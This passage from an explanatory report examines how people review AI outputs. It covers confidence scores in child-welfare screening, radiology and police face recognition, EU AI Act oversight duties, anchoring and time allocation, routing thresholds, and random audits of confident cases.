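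The workers could have reached better decisions without suspecting that a score was wrong, by giving more weight to other evidence. They had heard the call and could open the same records that the model used, which often contained the correct information. Their decisions are good evidence of independent judgment, but De-Arteaga and colleagues studied decisions rather than effort, so it is unclear whether workers spent longer on the wrongly scored cases.

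The screen also didn't mark those scores as doubtful, but the workers could still tell good scores from bad to some extent because they had other evidence. The radiologists had less additional evidence, since they relied mainly on the same X-ray that the AI had read.

De-Arteaga and colleagues note that these workers had learned to make decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score may be less practised at reading the records. The researchers also wonder whether explaining each score by listing its inputs on the screen would have helped workers spot the fault, or led them to trust the list and stop opening the original records.

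### Scores beside faces

Police face recognition software compares a picture of an unknown person with a large database and returns a list of possible matches, often with a score for each. An examiner then decides whether any of them shows the same person. Mistakes can lead to wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented cases in the United States as of March 2026.

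*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) tested whether a confidence score affects how people compare faces. The researchers showed 149 members of the public a robber's face from a surveillance camera and three similar-looking faces, all presumably of innocent people. They randomly assigned these three faces "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84.

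| Score shown | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The scores changed how similar the faces seemed to participants but not which person they picked. Almost three-quarters of participants identified one of the three innocent people, and they chose each about equally often. The similarity ratings support Stewart and Kukucka's conclusion that the scores biased people, but the identifications did not match their prediction.

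The face scored 98 always came first and the face scored 84 last, so the order may explain part of the effect on ratings. Many people also seem to have paid little attention, since only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item check about what they had seen. This inattention could have hidden an effect on their choices.

In a second task, the researchers attached personal details instead of scores. People who identified someone chose the man with a record of similar crimes 51% of the time, about twice as often as either of the others. The two tasks used different faces and different crimes, so they don't show that a criminal record is more persuasive than a score.

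In an experiment closer to real casework, described by Stewart and Kukucka, Dror and colleagues (2012) shuffled the lists of possible matches from a fingerprint database before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top, but the extra time did not stop the print's position from misleading them. They more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

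Showing a score may still be better than showing a bare verdict. Mueller (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave people in London the output of a highly accurate system, either as a similarity score or as "match" or "mismatch". They were equally accurate with both, but the bare verdict made them more inclined to answer "match" and overconfident on difficult pairs. The system made no errors on these faces, but every participant made some. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, also found that the human operator limited how well the human and system performed together.

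Police examiners might do better than members of the public, but many have had little training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report that found only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. They also cite tests in which professional facial examiners made errors about 30% of the time, and a study of mock crime scenes in which misleading information affected experienced investigators as much as students.

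### What the law requires reviewers to be told

Two articles of the EU AI Act cover what people must know when they use a high-risk AI system. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's level of accuracy, how the provider measured it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. The instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of people, where appropriate, and help users interpret the output, where applicable.

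Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness alone may achieve little, since warnings about miscalibrated confidence barely helped in Li and colleagues' study.

For some uses of face recognition, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. This requirement applies whatever the score, whereas in MASAI only the cases with the highest scores went to a second reader.

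These duties do not apply yet because an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as face recognition by police, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices.

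The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, states in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023 version) that meaningful human review requires reviewers to take an active part, weigh the recommendation against all the available information, and have the authority and competence to reject it. Allegheny County's call screeners met many of these requirements, although they needed approval to reject the strongest recommendations.

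The two articles and the UK guidance don't expressly require a system to show how uncertain it is about each case. A provider could argue that an overall accuracy figure in the manual is enough. A regulator might answer that users of some systems need a confidence figure for each case to interpret the output correctly, but under the Act that has to be decided system by system.

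## What makes a marked case get a real check?

Reviewers can still approve doubtful cases at a glance even when the screen shows a confidence figure for every case. In the simulated chemical plant, operators checked nearly all their warnings once they could open the raw data, so reviewers need access to the evidence. An organisation can also control how long a case stays on the screen, when the AI's answer appears, which cases go to a person and how it trains reviewers.

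### Reserving time for doubtful cases

People who see a proposed answer before forming their own tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, treat it as a trade-off between time and accuracy. Moving away from the AI's answer takes effort, so people stop at the first answer that seems plausible, and they stop sooner when they are short of time. In the paper's model, a reviewer combines three things:

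final odds = (evidence in the case)^α × (AI's answer)^β × (prior odds)^γ

The first two terms are likelihood ratios, and all three exponents are 1 for a reviewer who weighs everything correctly. Anchoring means that β is above 1. Suppose a student's record favours "fail" by 3 to 1, the AI's prediction favours "pass" by 2 to 1, and the prior odds are even. With β = 1, the odds are 3 to 2 for "fail". With β = 2, the AI's prediction counts as 4 to 1 and the reviewer wrongly answers "pass". (The radiologists made the opposite mistake, so not every reviewer is anchored.)

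To test whether more time helps, Rastogi and colleagues showed 47 people online an AI's predictions of whether students would pass a course and asked them to make their own. Each case stayed on screen for 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and nobody could move on early. In 8 of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants rejected 48% of these reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They rejected only about 10% of the other predictions, however long they had.

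This looks like better discernment, because greater scepticism would have raised rejection rates for both reversed and unaltered predictions. If the unaltered predictions are treated as good advice (about three-quarters of them were right), d′ rose from roughly 1.2 to 1.7. But the estimate of extra rejection is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per second. The reversed predictions may also have been easier to catch than real errors, because the model had originally got these cases right using the same facts participants saw.

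Rastogi and colleagues then worked out how to divide a fixed amount of time between cases. They assume that more time never lowers accuracy on low-confidence cases and never raises it on high-confidence ones. If so, the best policy is to give every high-confidence case the shortest time allowed and share the rest among the low-confidence cases. With an average of 17.5 seconds per case, a minimum of 10 seconds and equal numbers of each kind, the low-confidence cases get 25 seconds each.

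Part of the assumption is doubtful, namely that extra time on confident cases never helps. This would be true if reviewers with time to spare talked themselves out of good advice, as the fact-checkers often did, but not if the confident cases contained errors that a longer look would reveal. Rastogi and colleagues recommend keeping the minimum time above zero in case the AI's confidence is poorly calibrated.

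One study tested the policy on 479 people, using an AI that lacked three of the ten facts that participants could see. Training had led participants to expect the AI to be right 85% of the time. In the test, it was right in 60% of cases overall, including about half of the low-confidence cases and 70% of the rest.

| Group | Seconds per case | Right overall | Right where the AI was wrong with low confidence |
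|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for all cases | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, time assigned at random | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time at low confidence, no reason given | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| AI, more time at low confidence, with the confidence shown as "low" or "high" | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Giving participants more time on doubtful cases without telling them why made almost no difference. When they also learned that the AI's confidence was low, they rejected significantly more of its wrong answers in those cases. They were no more accurate overall than the other groups with AI, so they seem to have lost most of that gain on other cases. No group saw the confidence labels without the change in timing, so the labels alone might have had the same effect.

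The group that was not told why some cases got more time also accepted less of the AI's confident advice (84%, compared with 88% when every case had the same time), although it had less time to question that advice. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the long waits on poor predictions made the AI look worse than it was. If so, an organisation that reserves extra time for some cases should tell reviewers why.

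The drawback is that reviewers have to wait, and they can do that without working on the case. Only 15 of the 47 people in the smaller experiment said they frequently used all the time they had.

### Answering before the advice appears

Anchoring on the AI's answer can make people much less accurate. Given the same 25 seconds, people without AI were right on 61.8% of the cases where the AI made a low-confidence error, while people who saw its wrong answer without an explanation were right on 37.5%. A system could protect the reviewer's own judgment by asking for their answer before showing the AI's.

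Such a step is a cognitive forcing function, an interface feature that makes people think before they can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), cited by Rastogi and colleagues, reported that forcing functions can reduce over-reliance. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) note in *Are You Really Sure?* that forcing functions also made the experience worse for users.

Ma and colleagues found a similar trade-off when 241 people predicted incomes without an AI. One group had to say which facts favoured the opposite answer, and why their own might be wrong, before stating their confidence. This group was more accurate than a group that just answered, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. But they found the task more complex and mentally demanding than any other group did.

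Having people answer before they see the AI's answer isn't enough to make a confidence figure useful. In another of Ma and colleagues' experiments, 94 people predicted incomes, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final one. Those who also saw the AI's confidence accepted less wrong advice but rejected more correct advice than those who didn't, and accuracy did not differ significantly. This suggests that the figure made people less willing to accept the AI's advice in general, rather than better at judging when it was right. Li and colleagues' participants also answered first, and they still accepted more wrong advice when the AI overstated its confidence.

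The step also cancels much of the time saved by the AI's advice, because reviewers must work through even the clear cases on their own. An organisation could limit the step to marked cases, but reviewers would then soon learn that a request for their own answer means the AI is unsure, and some might discount its answer for that reason alone.

### Sending the middle range to a person

Software can also decide the clear cases itself and send the rest to reviewers. In the method Muric and Minton describe, the software answers "no" when a score is below a lower threshold and "yes" when it is above an upper one, and a person decides the cases in between. The number of cases to review therefore depends on how the scores are spread as well as on the thresholds. An organisation can cap this number and look for the pair of thresholds that gives the best results within the cap.

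Muric and Minton's main formula for the best result counts only the positive cases that the system finds, so software that labelled every case positive would score perfectly and need no reviewers. They also offer an alternative that counts all correct decisions, which suits most organisations better.

The table below shows the expected results of that alternative for 1,000 cases with calibrated scores. The scores follow one of the patterns in their simulations, with half clustered near 0 and half near 1. The last column assumes a reviewer who is right on 80% of the cases sent to them and decides without using the score.

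| Range sent to a person | Cases to review | Errors left if the reviewer is perfect | Errors left if the reviewer is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 118 | 118 |
| 20% to 80% | 141 | 81 | 109 |
| 10% to 90% | 515 | 28 | 131 |

Widening the range sent for review from 20–80% to 10–90% more than triples the workload. A perfect reviewer still removes many more errors, but a reviewer who is right 80% of the time does worse than the model deciding every case alone, because the model is right more than 80% of the time on the added cases. Sending more cases to people can therefore increase errors.

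A badly set threshold can send reviewers too many cases even when the model is almost always right. *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) describes a system that sorts photographs of steel surfaces by type of defect. It sends a case to a person if its confidence is below 0.90 or if its two most likely answers are less than 0.10 apart. The model was right on 268 of 270 test photographs, but the rule sent 237 of the 270 to a person.

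| Model's confidence | Photographs | Model right | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 12 | All |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 223 | All |
| 0.90 or more | 33 | 33 | None |

Both errors were in the lowest group, so a cut-off of 0.60 would have caught them with 14 reviews. At 0.90, a reviewer would find one error in about 118 cases and might reasonably stop looking. The model was badly underconfident in the middle group, where it was always right but its confidence averaged 80%. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya picked the cut-off by judgment, and they recommend calibrating the model and choosing a new cut-off for each factory.

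That doesn't make 0.60 safe, because it looks good only after the test results are known. The photographs were also clean. Accuracy fell to 88% when the researchers added mild blur, noise and changes in brightness, and to below 40% with stronger changes.

### A fixed share of cases

An organisation can avoid overwhelming reviewers by sending them a fixed share of cases. *Automated PD-L1 Tumor Proportion Scoring with Uncertainty-Guided Triage* (Xu, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for slides of lung tumours. The system estimates the percentage of tumour cells that carry the protein PD-L1, which helps doctors decide whether to offer immunotherapy. The thresholds for treatment decisions are 1% and 50%. Fifteen models score each slide, and the software sends people the 15% of slides on which the models disagree most.

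Of the 114 slides that the models had not trained on, the software referred 17. Its average error was 6.7 percentage points on all the slides and 5.0 on those it kept. Pathologists also disagreed less about the slides it kept (by 4.9 points on average, compared with 6.4), so the referred slides were hard for people too.

Referral did not help at the 1% cut-off. The system and the pathologists placed 19.9% of all slides on different sides of it, and 23.0% of the slides the system did not refer. When a slide's score is close to 1%, all fifteen models can give nearly the same score and still be on the wrong side, so the system does not count the slide as uncertain even though it is borderline.

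Xu and colleagues therefore added flags for scores near the cut-offs. Of 21 slides flagged as possibly scored too high at the 1% cut-off, 7 (33%) were, compared with 11% of all slides. Of 8 flagged as possibly scored too low at the 50% cut-off, 4 (50%) were, compared with 5% of all slides. The team developed the flagging rules on the same group of slides, so the flags may be less accurate on new ones.

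The flags are only advisory. If the fifteen models agree, the software automatically reports the score with a note, even if the score may put the slide on the wrong side of a treatment cut-off. A pathologist remains responsible for every final report, so the note's effect depends on whether pathologists act on it. Xu and colleagues call for a study that measures the effect on pathologists' accuracy and review time.

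Referring a fixed share of cases keeps the workload steady but lets the number of remaining errors vary. On images from two other hospitals, which included a stain that the models had not trained on, the average error was 20.5 points with 10% of the images referred and still 12.4 points with half referred. A clinic that kept referring 15% would review the same number of cases each day and might not notice that the system had become much less accurate.

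### What to show the person who gets the case

Once a case has reached a person, showing them the AI's answer and score may do more harm than good. The fact-checkers gained almost nothing from seeing exact probabilities after the software had handled the cases it was confident about, and AI probabilities near the middle of the scale made the radiologists' judgments worse. Rastogi and colleagues' participants also did much better on cases the AI got wrong with low confidence when they never saw its answer.

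But hiding the AI's answer also takes away good advice. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, people were about equally accurate overall with and without the AI. A compromise is to tell reviewers that the software has referred the case, ask for their answer, and then reveal the AI's. Reviewers would know that the case needs care before they see an answer that could anchor them.

Giving a reason for the referral could help the reviewer decide what to check. For example, a pathologist who reads "few tumour cells on this slide" might look for more tissue. But some reasons also reveal the AI's answer. If the reason is "possible under-scoring at 50%", the pathologist learns that the system's score is below 50% and that the true value may be higher, and either piece of information could anchor their judgement.

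### Guidance and training

Reviewers may also not know what to do with an uncertain answer. In *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?* (2025), Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn argue that research has focused on what is technically available and often overlooked what users need. They pair displays of a model's uncertainty with guidance about what the AI can do. For a dermatologist, this guidance might explain that the model was trained on few examples of a certain type of mole.

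Ma and colleagues tried to help reviewers better judge their own accuracy. They measured the average gap between people's stated confidence and their accuracy. For example, someone might say they are 90% sure of ten answers and get seven right, then 60% sure of ten others and get six right. The gaps are 20 points and zero, which average to 10 points.

In the experiment without AI, Ma and colleagues compared three ways of reducing this gap. Arguing for the opposite answer worked but was tiring. Betting up to 10 coins on each answer did not significantly reduce the gap, perhaps because 10 coins were worth only five cents. Feedback on 20 practice cases, which showed people when they had been too sure or not sure enough, reduced the gap without making the task less pleasant, but this method takes extra time and needs cases with known answers.

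People were also poor judges of whether they needed the training. Those who got no training had the largest gap between confidence and accuracy, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the feedback group rated theirs.

The researchers then gave the feedback to 57 people before they worked with an AI, while another 60 worked with the AI but got no feedback. Everyone answered first, then saw the AI's answer and confidence. When they disagreed with the AI, people who had received the feedback more often went with whichever side was more confident. Their final answers were more accurate and they under-relied on the AI less, but their over-reliance did not fall significantly.

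The improvement may have come from people learning to predict incomes better rather than from using the AI better. The training included 20 extra cases with answers, and trained people's accuracy was already higher before they saw the AI's answer (78%, compared with 75% for the AI itself). They were also no better than untrained people at choosing the right answer when they disagreed with the AI.

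The training also led people to make more errors when the AI was confident and wrong or unsure and right, though they made fewer when it was confident and right or unsure and wrong. Following whichever is more confident, the reviewer or the AI, is sensible on average, but it makes reviewers more likely to accept the AI's confident errors.

### Checking the confident cases

Routing and reserved time also take attention away from cases where the AI is confident, so an organisation needs another way to find errors in those cases. It can pick some of them at random and have someone check them thoroughly, preferably without seeing the AI's answer first.

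If a share e of the confident cases is wrong, the chance that n random checks include no errors is (1 − e)^n. For a 95% chance of including at least one error, that must be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e)

For an error rate of 5%, the result is 58.4, so the organisation needs 59 checks. Radiologists in the X-ray experiment took 154 seconds per patient, and at that pace 59 checks would take about two and a half hours.

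The calculation assumes that the checker recognises every error. If the checker catches only a share s of them, e × s replaces e in the formula.

| Error rate in the confident cases | Checks needed if the checker catches every error | If the checker catches 60% | If the checker catches 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 | 299 |
| 2% | 149 | 249 | 748 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 | 1,497 |

Glancing at many cases can therefore reveal less than checking a few carefully. The same numbers apply to each group the organisation wants to know about.

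The steel system was right on all 33 of the photographs that it could decide alone, but so few cases are weak evidence of its reliability. A system that is wrong 5% of the time would also get all 33 right about 18% of the time. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya give a 95% interval for the system's accuracy that extends down to 89%.

Finding one error in 59 checks doesn't prove there is a serious problem. Even if the true error rate were 1%, 59 checks would turn up at least one error about 45% of the time. An error should prompt a larger sample before anyone shuts the system down.

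Random checks measure the AI's errors but not how many of them reviewers catch in ordinary work. An organisation can measure that by planting cases with a known wrong recommendation in the queue. Rastogi and colleagues planted such errors by reversing predictions, and people given 10 seconds missed about half of them.

Planted errors have drawbacks. Rastogi and colleagues limited theirs to 8 in 36 because participants who saw too many obvious mistakes might have stopped trusting the AI. At work, someone must also make sure that a planted recommendation never reaches a patient or customer if the reviewer approves it. A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of one person's catch rate. A reviewer who catches 6 out of 10 could have a true rate from about 31% to 83%. Pooling results gives a better estimate for the whole team without planting more errors in anyone's queue.

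Audited cases can also provide the known answers needed for feedback training. Reviewers who work through them would encounter some of the AI's confident errors, which they would otherwise rarely see.
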